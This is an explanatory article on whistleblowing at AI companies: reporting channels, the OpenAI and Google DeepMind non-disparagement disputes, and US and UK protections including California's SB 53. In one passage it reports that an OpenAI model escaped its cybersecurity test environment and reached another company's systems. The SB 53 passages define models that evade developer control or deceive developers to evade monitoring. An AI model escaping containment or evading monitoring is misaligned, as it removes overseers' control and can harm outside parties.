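# Whistleblowing channels inside AI companies: confidentiality agreements, junior staff and reporting colleagues

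## What is a reporting channel, and what do people report through it?

A reporting channel is any route a company provides for staff to raise a concern, such as a manager, a hotline, a web form or a named officer. Whistleblowing is broader, and happens when an insider discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who may be able to act on it. Staff at AI companies use reporting channels to object to something the company is doing and to pass on a worry about a co-worker, which are different purposes but easy to confuse.

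Two invented cases at one AI company show the difference. An engineer eight months into her first job is helping to prepare a model whose release is behind schedule. The company's published safety policy calls for a test of how much the model helps someone planning a cyberattack. Somebody has ticked the test as done on the checklist, but she can see from the logs that nobody ran it.

A few weeks later, she is in the office at eleven at night and sees a teammate copying folders from the shared drive onto his own disk. He has been missing meetings, looks ill, and shuts the laptop when she walks over.

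Her report is about the company if it concerns the skipped test, and about a colleague if it concerns the teammate.

The skipped test sets her against people with more power. Her manager may be the person who ticked the box, so the most obvious channel may be the hardest for her to use. If the model turns out to be dangerous, it will hurt strangers who never hear of the checklist. Her report has to reach somebody who can delay the launch and doesn't answer to the launch team. In a good outcome, someone runs the test, or someone with the authority to waive it writes down why, and nobody necessarily has to lose a job.

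When she reports a teammate, she holds the power, because he is one person of roughly her own rank and a report could end his career. The company may lose its secrets, but he may also lose a good deal if she has misread the scene, and she doesn't really know what she saw. He may have permission to make a backup, be careless about the rules, be struggling with some strain at home, or be taking the files to a competitor. Security staff use the term "insider risk" for the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, by accident or on purpose. The security team needs to know about the disk, but someone in human resources or a health service also needs to know about him, and a good outcome could well be time off and some help.

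### Why both reports often land on the same desk

Many companies use the same channels for reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists "exfiltration of internal information" as an example of misconduct, and gaps in launch processes or in red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) as examples of AI safety concerns. Staff can report both kinds to the compliance team or through its hotline, the Integrity Line. Microsoft directs staff with concerns about its AI safety framework to "our existing concern reporting channels", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own; Google's general code of conduct sets out the channels. Anthropic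 separates the two kinds of report more, and its *Voluntary Commitments* list three routes for AI safety concerns alone: an emergency alert system, a general forum, and an anonymous line for possible breaches of the company's safety commitments.

The reasons for using one channel for both safety concerns and misconduct are mostly practical. A large company probably already has a hotline for fraud and harassment, staffed by people who know how to keep a name confidential. A shared channel also means that an engineer doesn't have to classify her concern before reporting it, which can be difficult. At OpenAI, noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, is an AI safety concern, while an intentional violation of a safety policy is misconduct. An engineer who finds a violation in a log file can't tell from the file whether it was intentional.

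The drawback is that an office that mainly investigates who broke a rule is an odd place to report a worry that a teammate is unwell. That worry doesn't fit easily into either of OpenAI's categories.

### The basic vocabulary

Internal reporting stays within the organisation. *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*, the opening chapter of the European Union's whistleblower directive, defines external reporting as reporting to a competent authority, and treats making the information public as a separate act called public disclosure. Researchers often use "external" more broadly, for reports to anyone outside the organisation, including newspapers.

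ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), an international standard for organisations that run reporting channels, separates confidential reports from anonymous ones. The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and tells only those who need to know, unless the reporter consents to wider disclosure or the law requires it. This protection depends on the recipient's discretion. Anonymous reporting depends on it less because the recipient doesn't know who made the report, but investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions. OpenAI addresses this with a hotline that carries messages both ways. The contents of an anonymous report can also narrow down who made it, for example if only four people can read the test logs it draws on.

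A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, forbids sharing specified confidential information. It might stop the engineer from showing the logs to a journalist. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with information that is already public, so it might stop her from calling the company careless long after she has left. People disagree about how far either agreement can be enforced against someone who raises a safety concern.

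A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids punishing someone for making. Which reports qualify depends on the statute. Retaliation is any harm that a person suffers at work because they made or supported a report. Dismissal is the clearest example. OpenAI also counts a pattern of deliberately isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and many disputes would probably be about whether that exclusion applies. ISO's nearest term, detrimental conduct, is broader because it includes failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm to the reporter.

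Protection usually depends on reasonable belief, so a reporter needs grounds for a concern but not proof. ISO asks for a belief that is based on what the person observed, experienced or knew, and that someone else in the same position would share. The European Union asks for reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of reporting. Suppose the engineer reports the skipped test, and it then emerges that another team ran it on different machines. She was wrong, but she is still protected under this standard. If she had known about the other team's test when she reported, she would not be protected.

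### One report from start to finish

ISO divides the handling of a report into receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding, all of which happen after someone has spoken up. For the engineer, the process starts earlier. She notices a problem, decides whether to report it, and tells someone. The company then sorts the report, investigates it, reaches an outcome and gives her feedback. Her concern about the skipped test can be dropped at any of these steps.

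To notice a problem, she needs access to the logs and enough knowledge of the policy to see that a test is missing. She also has to trust her own judgment. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with the founder of a group that supports AI insiders, gives results from a survey of staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Roughly half of the respondents doubted they could tell whether a particular observation was a serious cause for concern.

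Then she has to decide before the launch date. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with dates from 1978 to 2020. At least 67% of these people made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That may be quick enough for a long-running fraud, but a model that had skipped its test could by then have been in public use for most of the year. At least 43% feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. These figures cover only people who went ahead, because those who kept quiet don't get onto lists of notable whistleblowers.

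*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust the internal reporting system. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. If the engineer doesn't know whom to tell, she may simply mention the test to her manager, and the report may go no further if the manager approved the shortcut.

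If a report does reach compliance, someone has to decide what kind of report it is, how urgent it is, and who should handle it, a step that ISO calls triage. A report of a skipped test can look much like a complaint about deadlines. A report that is too vague may also stall. OpenAI, for example, warns staff that it might not be able to investigate one.

The kind of inquiry that follows depends on how the report is classified. At OpenAI, an investigator handles an allegation of misconduct by collecting documents, interviewing people and trying to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy. An AI safety concern gets a review of whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. There may be good reasons for this difference, because researchers disagree in good faith about risk. But finding that the right people made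 the decision doesn't establish that they decided correctly, so an engineer who expected a ruling on that will be disappointed.

Even when an inquiry confirms a problem, the company may not correct it in time. Compliance may confirm that nobody ran the test but have no power to delay the launch, or may confirm it only after the launch.

Feedback is the last stage and is easy to neglect. For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. For AI safety concerns, it promises to tell the reporter when the review has ended but sets no deadline. The European Parliament's summary of the EU directive gives three months for follow-up, counted from the end of an initial seven-day period. A reporter who hears nothing will reasonably assume that nothing happened, and may tell colleagues so. Even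 if the company handles the teammate's case well, the employee who reported him may never find out, because his privacy limits what anyone can tell her.

People whose internal reports fail tend to take them outside the organisation. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported internally, while at least 83% made their final report externally. The sample surely exaggerates this shift, because people don't become famous for reporting problems that their company quietly fixes, but Beri and Baker cite other research with the same pattern. In AI, the outside recipient is often a journalist. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) identified sixteen cases in about a year in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists, with examples dating from March 2025 to February 2026. The count doesn't show how many of these insiders had tried an internal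 channel first.

### "See something, say something"

Employers often borrow a slogan from public transport to encourage reporting. Fernandez (2010), in *A Phrase for Safety After 9/11 Goes Global*, traces "If You See Something, Say Something" to Allen Kay, a Manhattan advertising executive who wrote it on an index card on 12 September 2001. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority had it on subway cars, buses and trains by early 2003. (Popik, in *“If you see something, say something” (safety slogan)*, found an earlier use by an FBI official, against drugs, in 1988.) The US Department of Homeland Security took the slogan national in July 2010 under licence from the transit authority, according to DHS's *About the Campaign*. Kay modelled it on the wartime slogan "Loose Lips Sink Ships", but wanted people to talk rather than keep quiet. Staff at an AI company are asked to do both, keeping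 the company's secrets and reporting problems. Kay's slogan assumes that noticing a problem is harder than reporting it, which is plausible for a passenger who sees an unattended bag, calls a hotline and goes home. For an engineer who sees an empty log on her screen, reporting is the harder part, because the people she would be reporting decide whether she gets promoted.

The security writer Bruce Schneier disliked the campaign even on the subway. In *If You See Something, Say Something* (2010), he argued that people don't need reminding to call the police, and that the slogan in effect invited them to report people who are different. Homeland Security responded by telling the public to report behaviour and disregard race, religion and appearance. The distinction is also useful in an office, where an employee could report a colleague for copying folders to a private disk, but would only have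 reason to ask how he is if he looked ill.

### Why AI companies depend on insiders

Insiders are the main source of whistleblowing in most industries. Beri and Baker's sample was at least 90% insiders, and they cite a count from the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which 62% of whistleblowers were insiders. Several features of AI development make outsiders even less able to take insiders' place.

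Much of the evidence is secret. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, stated in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, with only weak obligations to share it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about risk mitigations and 15% for transparency about the effects of their models once in use. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that trade secrecy and copyright can block disclosure, and that whistleblowing has worked well in other fields where one side holds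 most of the information.

The evidence is also technical. Only someone who knows which runs a log should contain can tell that one is missing, and that person is usually an employee.

Finally, the conduct a person wants to report may be legal. Ordinary whistleblower protections centre on illegal acts, and Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that a company which releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The skipped test is such a case. The gap has narrowed since then. California now has a Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and OpenAI tells its staff that they can report the company's failures to comply with it to the state's attorney general. Plenty of worrying conduct probably still falls outside any statute, and in those cases the main safeguard is a colleague's willingness to speak.

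Outside reviewers could take over part of the job, but they too depend on staff who will talk to them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees may fear breaching their confidentiality agreements by sharing information with a reviewer. Even if an auditor asked the engineer directly about that test, she might not know whether her contract lets her answer.

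## What do confidentiality agreements stop AI staff from saying?

Whether the engineer may answer the auditor depends partly on agreements she signed in her first week. She may sign more when she leaves. These agreements can restrict what she says about the company for the rest of her life. Some of the restrictions are ordinary and sensible. A court would refuse to enforce others, but she has no easy way to tell which.

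### What the secrecy is for

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, cost a great deal to produce, and anyone who copies them has the model. A researcher who joins a competitor can share the training methods she remembers. Some technical details are also dangerous. If somebody had run the cyberattack test, the logs would contain the prompts that got the model to help an attacker, and the help it gave.

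Secrecy also makes it easier for researchers to argue in writing. If they expect their memos to leak, they will probably write fewer, and a company needs those memos to decide whether a model is safe.

Insiders can also be wrong. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of a dispute at Google DeepMind, cautions that criticising an employer doesn't make someone an impartial judge of it. The critic may misjudge a risk or lack the business context, and the company may be unable to correct her in public without disclosing more than she did.

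These are strong reasons for a duty to protect weights, methods and attack prompts, but much weaker reasons for some other clauses that AI staff have signed.

### What each clause does

A confidentiality agreement's reach depends on how it defines confidential information. A narrow definition lists things like source code, model weights and customer data. A broad one covers all non-public information about the business, including the fact that a launch is late or that nobody ran a test. Broad definitions are hardest on junior staff, who can't guess which facts the company would try to enforce the agreement over, whereas senior managers have a better idea and may also have a lawyer.

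Confidentiality duties normally continue after an employee leaves. This makes sense for trade secrets, which the law protects for as long as they stay secret. But a duty with no end date also covers outdated information, and much of what an AI company kept quiet two years ago is now mostly of historical interest. The duty restricts former employees, who would otherwise be the freest to talk because the company can't fire them.

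A former employee can breach a non-disparagement clause without revealing anything confidential, for example by reading a newspaper story about the company and saying that it behaved badly. Companies can argue that the public treats a former insider's opinion as inside information, and that mutual non-disparagement promises are a normal part of settling a dispute. These arguments are reasonable for a negotiated settlement in which both sides promise something, but weak for a standard form that every new hire signs.

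Some agreements also forbid signers from mentioning the agreement itself. Signers then can't explain their silence, so outsiders can't tell a former employee who has no complaints from one who has promised to say nothing. Current staff also don't find out what the company will ask them to sign when they leave.

The harshest clause takes away a former researcher's equity. The company can cancel her shares without starting a lawsuit, which would be slow, expensive and embarrassing, and which it might lose. If the shares have vested, she has already worked long enough to earn them, so she loses past pay. The threat is greatest for people with long service, who also tend to know the most.

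Carve-outs are sentences that preserve the signer's right to talk to named regulators, and a well-drafted one can undo much of an agreement's deterrent effect. But a carve-out that lists the securities regulator and the employment discrimination agency will mean little to an engineer worried about a cyberattack test, who may not recognise either as the place to report it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

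OpenAI used most of these clauses together. In May 2024, after several well-known safety researchers had left the company, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that she had seen its exit agreement. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, she wrote that it barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

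The threat was based on documents that staff had accepted long before. OpenAI paid part of its compensation in profit participation units, a form of equity. Business Insider put the typical grant at around $500,000 a year, on top of a $300,000 base salary. Four years of such grants would total $2 million before any rise in the company's value. Under the grant agreements, departing staff had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. OpenAI reminded them of this in its exit letter.

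A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. OpenAI's release also contained the lifetime non-disparagement clause. An employee could therefore have agreed years earlier to sign "a release" and learned what was in it only when she left. Vox later reported that in two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and decide what to do about a seven-figure sum.

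Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. The New York Times valued the equity he expected to lose at about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to tell others that the secret agreement existed.

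OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the day after Piper's first report. He confirmed that the provision existed, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and promised to drop the clause from its exit papers. He also wrote that he hadn't known about the clause and should have. Vox then published leaked documents, which Gizmodo took as a sign that he had known. They included incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity, signed by Altman on 10 April 2023. Business Insider reported that Piper had described the powers over equity in those papers as nearly arbitrary, and quoted a California employment lawyer who called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". Altman may not have read every page he signed, but his signature makes it hard to treat the terms as a stray addition by someone junior.

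OpenAI reversed its position on 23 May in a memo to former staff, reported by CNBC and carried by NBC Los Angeles. It wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed, and apologised for changing the language so late. It also told CNBC that it would release former employees from their non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Quartz. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, so some apparently stayed under the old terms.

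OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled an equity unit was much better evidence that nobody had lost money than that nobody had kept quiet. If the threat of cancellation kept people quiet, the company would have had no need to carry it out.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic included non-disparagement clauses in some past severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this on the forum LessWrong in July 2024. He said the company was removing the clauses from its standard agreement and would not enforce the old ones.

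### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

Kokotajlo helped to organise the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, in which the signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

The first principle asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. The second asked for a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise. The third asked for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise risks with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protected trade secrets. The last and most contentious asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

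The signatories accepted that staff should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one existed, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. So they wanted publication to come last, after the other steps had failed. A company and a worried employee will often disagree about whether those steps have failed, and the letter doesn't name anyone to decide.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific allegation in the newspaper interview that accompanied the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the charges might seem thin because the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. That is plausible, but the signatories would also have said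 little if they had little to tell, and an outsider can't distinguish the two cases.

In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices companies' dealings with investors. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up the financial awards the SEC pays whistleblowers. They also alleged that the non-disparagement terms contained no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the commission to inspect all the company's agreements and fine it for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential,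 so outsiders can't easily find out what became of the complaint.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In autumn 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London began a similar argument. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on running electricity grids more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She then criticised the company publicly, although her contract banned her from doing so for life.

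Liguori told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job for her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Much of what she objected to had already appeared in newspapers, so a confidentiality clause would have done little to stop her from repeating it. The main obstacle was the non-disparagement clause.

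Her departure prompted colleagues to check their own contracts, where they found similar clauses, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026). Some had apparently been working under a lifetime restriction without knowing or remembering it.

The Washington Post first reported the internal dispute on 3 November 2026. Spider's Web reported that the contract the newspaper saw set no end date for the restriction. Two current employees, speaking anonymously, said such terms made it harder to tell the public about the possible consequences of AI. Dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some referred to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). The number of people with the lifetime clause in their contracts is not public, according to Radar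 Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

Staff wanted Google to delete the clause from contracts that people had already signed, but The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* confirmed that the company had left those contracts unchanged. Instead, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. A spokesperson said that a recent update to new hires' contracts had removed the part extending the ban beyond employment. Google also said that it encouraged open discussion of safety and had internal channels for concerns.

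A promise not to enforce a clause helps, but it is weaker than deleting the clause because a later executive could decide to enforce it. If Google did sue, the former employee could argue that the company should keep its promise, but she would have to pay a lawyer to do so. According to Radar Digital, the change to new contracts only stopped the ban on public criticism from continuing after employment ends. New hires therefore still seem to be barred from criticizing the company publicly while they work there, when their knowledge is most current.

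### What a contract cannot lawfully forbid

Neither the United States nor Britain voids confidentiality agreements in general. Instead, a patchwork of rules makes exceptions, most of which depend on who receives the information and whether somebody may have broken the law. (Protection from being sacked for using these exceptions is a separate matter.)

Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has barred anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from contacting the commission's staff about a possible securities violation. This includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", with a limited exception for information covered by lawyers' duties to clients.

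The commission has read this rule broadly. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form saying that witnesses in internal investigations could be disciplined if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no case in which the form had stopped anyone from speaking. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. That case matters for AI because it shows that the rule applies to private companies too.

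The rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities law. It would cover a report about the skipped test if the company had told investors that it ran every test in its safety policy. It would probably not cover the report merely because the model was dangerous.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects whistleblowers from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret "in confidence" to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, or refer in them to a policy that does. An employer that leaves it out can still sue an employee under the Act, but can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from her.

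This helps an engineer who needs to show a lawyer the logs. It doesn't help her if she shows them to a journalist, or if everything the company did was legal. Its wording also covers only liability under trade secret law, so a company might still try to sue for breach of contract. A court may well refuse to enforce a contract against someone who confidentially reported a crime, though.

**California law** goes further. Employers can't adopt rules that prevent staff from telling a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Staff are also free to disclose their working conditions. The Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, restricts non-disparagement agreements that would stop an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has barred frontier developers from using contracts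 to stop certain safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. This provision is unusual because the danger doesn't have to involve a violation of law.

**The National Labor Relations Act**, the main federal law on collective action at work, protects employees who act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the board that administers the Act decided that an employer can break the law just by offering a severance agreement that asks staff to give up these rights. A federal appeals court upheld the outcome in 2024 without adopting the board's wider reasoning, and in February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance based on the decision. Even read broadly, the Act protects complaints about launch deadlines and overwork much more clearly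 than warnings that a model might harm the public.

**Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996** is the most important provision for DeepMind's staff in London. It makes any agreement between a worker and an employer "void in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. It applies to settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, and it can help people who have already left. A protected disclosure must concern a listed wrong, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health or safety. The conditions are stricter for disclosures to the press.

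Section 43J voids a confidentiality clause only "in so far as" it prevents a protected disclosure, so the clause still applies to everything else. A former employee who warns that a model endangers lives may be able to rely on the section, but one who says that the company's leaders are reckless and greedy probably can't. A further reform, in the Employment Rights Act 2025, is aimed at agreements that hide harassment and discrimination, so it does little to protect someone who warns about a model.

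### One broad clause

Suppose the engineer works in California and her contract contains this invented but fairly typical sentence: "Employee shall not, during or after employment, disclose any non-public information about the Company to any third party, or make any statement that may harm its reputation." The law allows her to say more than this sentence suggests, but a junior employee who reads it literally will conclude that she can't discuss the skipped test with anyone outside the company.

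| What she wants to do | What she would take the clause to mean | Can the clause lawfully stop her? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the logs to her own lawyer to ask whether the company broke the law | Forbidden, because a lawyer is a third party | Almost certainly not |
| Tell the SEC that the company misled investors about its testing | Forbidden | No |
| Tell the state's attorney general that the company broke California's frontier AI law | Forbidden | No, if she has reasonable cause to believe it |
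| Complain with teammates about unsafe hours before the launch | Risky | Generally not, unless she is a supervisor |
| Tell a journalist that nobody ran the test | Forbidden | Quite possibly, even if she hands over no documents |
| Call the company careless after she leaves | Forbidden for life | Unclear; she is safest if she is disclosing unlawful conduct |
| Publish attack prompts or give the weights to a competitor | Forbidden | Yes |

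She reads the last row correctly, and that is the row the company has the best reason to care about. Most of her mistakes are in the first four rows, which concern lawyers, regulators and colleagues. A lawyer would be most useful to her on the two uncertain rows, but a cautious lawyer would probably tell her to keep quiet in those cases.

A narrower contract could protect the same secrets, and the company would lose very little by using it. The contract could name model weights, source code, training methods and attack prompts as confidential, and state plainly that the employee may talk to a lawyer or report to a government agency.

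### Why an unenforceable clause still works

Companies have little reason to write the narrower version. If a court strikes out an overbroad clause, the company usually loses only the part it was never entitled to enforce. Fines like KBR's are small for a large company. Meanwhile, everyone who signed has to guess which parts are enforceable. One DeepMind employee told the Washington Post, in a remark Wilkins quotes, that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Intent is hard to prove, and lawyers do copy old templates without much thought, but the effect on the signer would be the same.

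The best measurements of how unenforceable agreements affect behaviour come from non-competes, which forbid staff to join a competitor. Some US states, including California, refuse to enforce most non-competes, but employers there use them anyway. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 people in the US labour force. Workers with non-competes were less likely to change jobs, and more likely to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforced such agreements. Workers with unenforceable non-competes often cited the agreement as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer, especially if they thought a lawsuit was likely.

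The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. People who sign non-competes may differ from people who don't, and turning down a job is a different decision from speaking to a regulator. For AI staff, the comparison could be biased in either direction. They can afford better legal advice than most workers, but they may have millions of dollars in equity to lose, and warning the public doesn't raise their pay as a new job might.

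There is less research on confidentiality agreements themselves. Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Starr, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, looked at state laws that stopped employers from using such agreements to conceal unlawful conduct. After the laws passed, workers posted more negative information about their employers on the review site Glassdoor. This suggests that the agreements had kept workers from making complaints they were otherwise willing to make, and it is closer to the present question because it concerns speech. However, posting an anonymous review is a much smaller step than filing a report that names a model and a missing test.

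Liguori told Ette Media that breaking the clause at Google taught her there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". A company or a regulator could correct that perception by telling staff what the law allows, but research on non-competes suggests that this would only partly solve the problem. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that employees tend to believe their non-competes are enforceable even when they aren't. Telling some of them the truth changed what they believed and what they expected to do. Yet some still gave weight to a clause that they now knew no court would uphold, perhaps because they had given their word or because winning a lawsuit is still expensive. On that evidence, Google's assurance to its former staff will free some of them to speak, and deleting the clause would probably free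 more.

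## Which laws protect AI staff who report, and whom do they leave out?

Even if no contract stops the engineer from reporting the skipped test, the company could fire her for doing so. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so she needs a statute that forbids firing her for reporting. The statutes most likely to apply mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, and a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law.

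*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap in protection with a recent incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government, it isn't clear that any law would have protected them. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Laws for private-sector staff usually cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against investors.

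Legislators had a decent reason for tying protection to lawbreaking, because a judge can look up whether a rule existed but can't easily decide whether a model was dangerous, especially when the company's own researchers disagree. A legislature can address this by protecting reports of danger anyway, or by turning safety promises into legal duties, so that reporting a broken promise counts as reporting lawbreaking. California has done both, and the new legal duties probably help more people.

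### What staff can report under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Covered staff can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,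 or evades the control of its developer or user.

The skipped test fits this definition badly. It would have measured how much the model helps a person plan a cyberattack. Under the Act, expert help counts if the person is making one of the listed weapons, and a cyberattack counts if the model acts more or less alone. A model that helps a human hacker attack a hospital seems to meet neither condition, even if many patients die.

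The engineer has a stronger claim to protection if she reports a violation of the Act itself. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the test was part of that framework, the company broke the law by skipping it, and could break it again by telling the public it ran the test. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the Act. A smaller frontier developer has no duty to publish a framework, so skipping the same test there might be legal.

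She can take her report to the state's attorney general, who has a whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. Inside the company, she can take it to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53's ban on retaliation doesn't mention reports to other recipients she might reasonably choose, such as journalists, foreign regulators or teammates without authority. It also doesn't mention reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office accepts reports of safety incidents from the public.

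Large developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports, and here a good-faith belief is enough. The company must give the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused. But if the model ships next week, customers may already be using it when the engineer gets her first update and the board first hears about the test.

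All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by giving each of them a written notice to acknowledge every year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the Act for this because staff need reminding. But the company owes the notice only to covered employees, so it has to decide who they are, and a junior employee who never receives one may conclude that she has no rights.

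If the company retaliates, the engineer can sue. She must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in what happened to her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, taking into account the effect on other staff who might speak up. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. The Act lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for certain violations, but not for retaliation.

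The burden of proof matters because companies seldom admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and an outsider can't tell who is right. SB 53 makes such cases easier for employees to win, but it probably wouldn't have covered this one, because child-safety concerns fall well outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

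### A junior engineer, a contractor and an intern

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by an out-of-control model, certain thefts of model weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

The definition has no seniority requirement, so the engineer is very likely covered if her job is to run safety tests, even after only eight months at the company. If her job is to package the model for release, and she opened the logs only because a build had failed, it is doubtful that she is covered. She would have seen the same missing test, but the company could argue that assessing risk was someone else's responsibility.

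An employee outside SB 53's definition can still use California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and SB 53 expressly preserves this route. The statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to an employee who can investigate. Without SB 53, she loses the right to an anonymous channel and the protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but she can still report that the company violated its framework.

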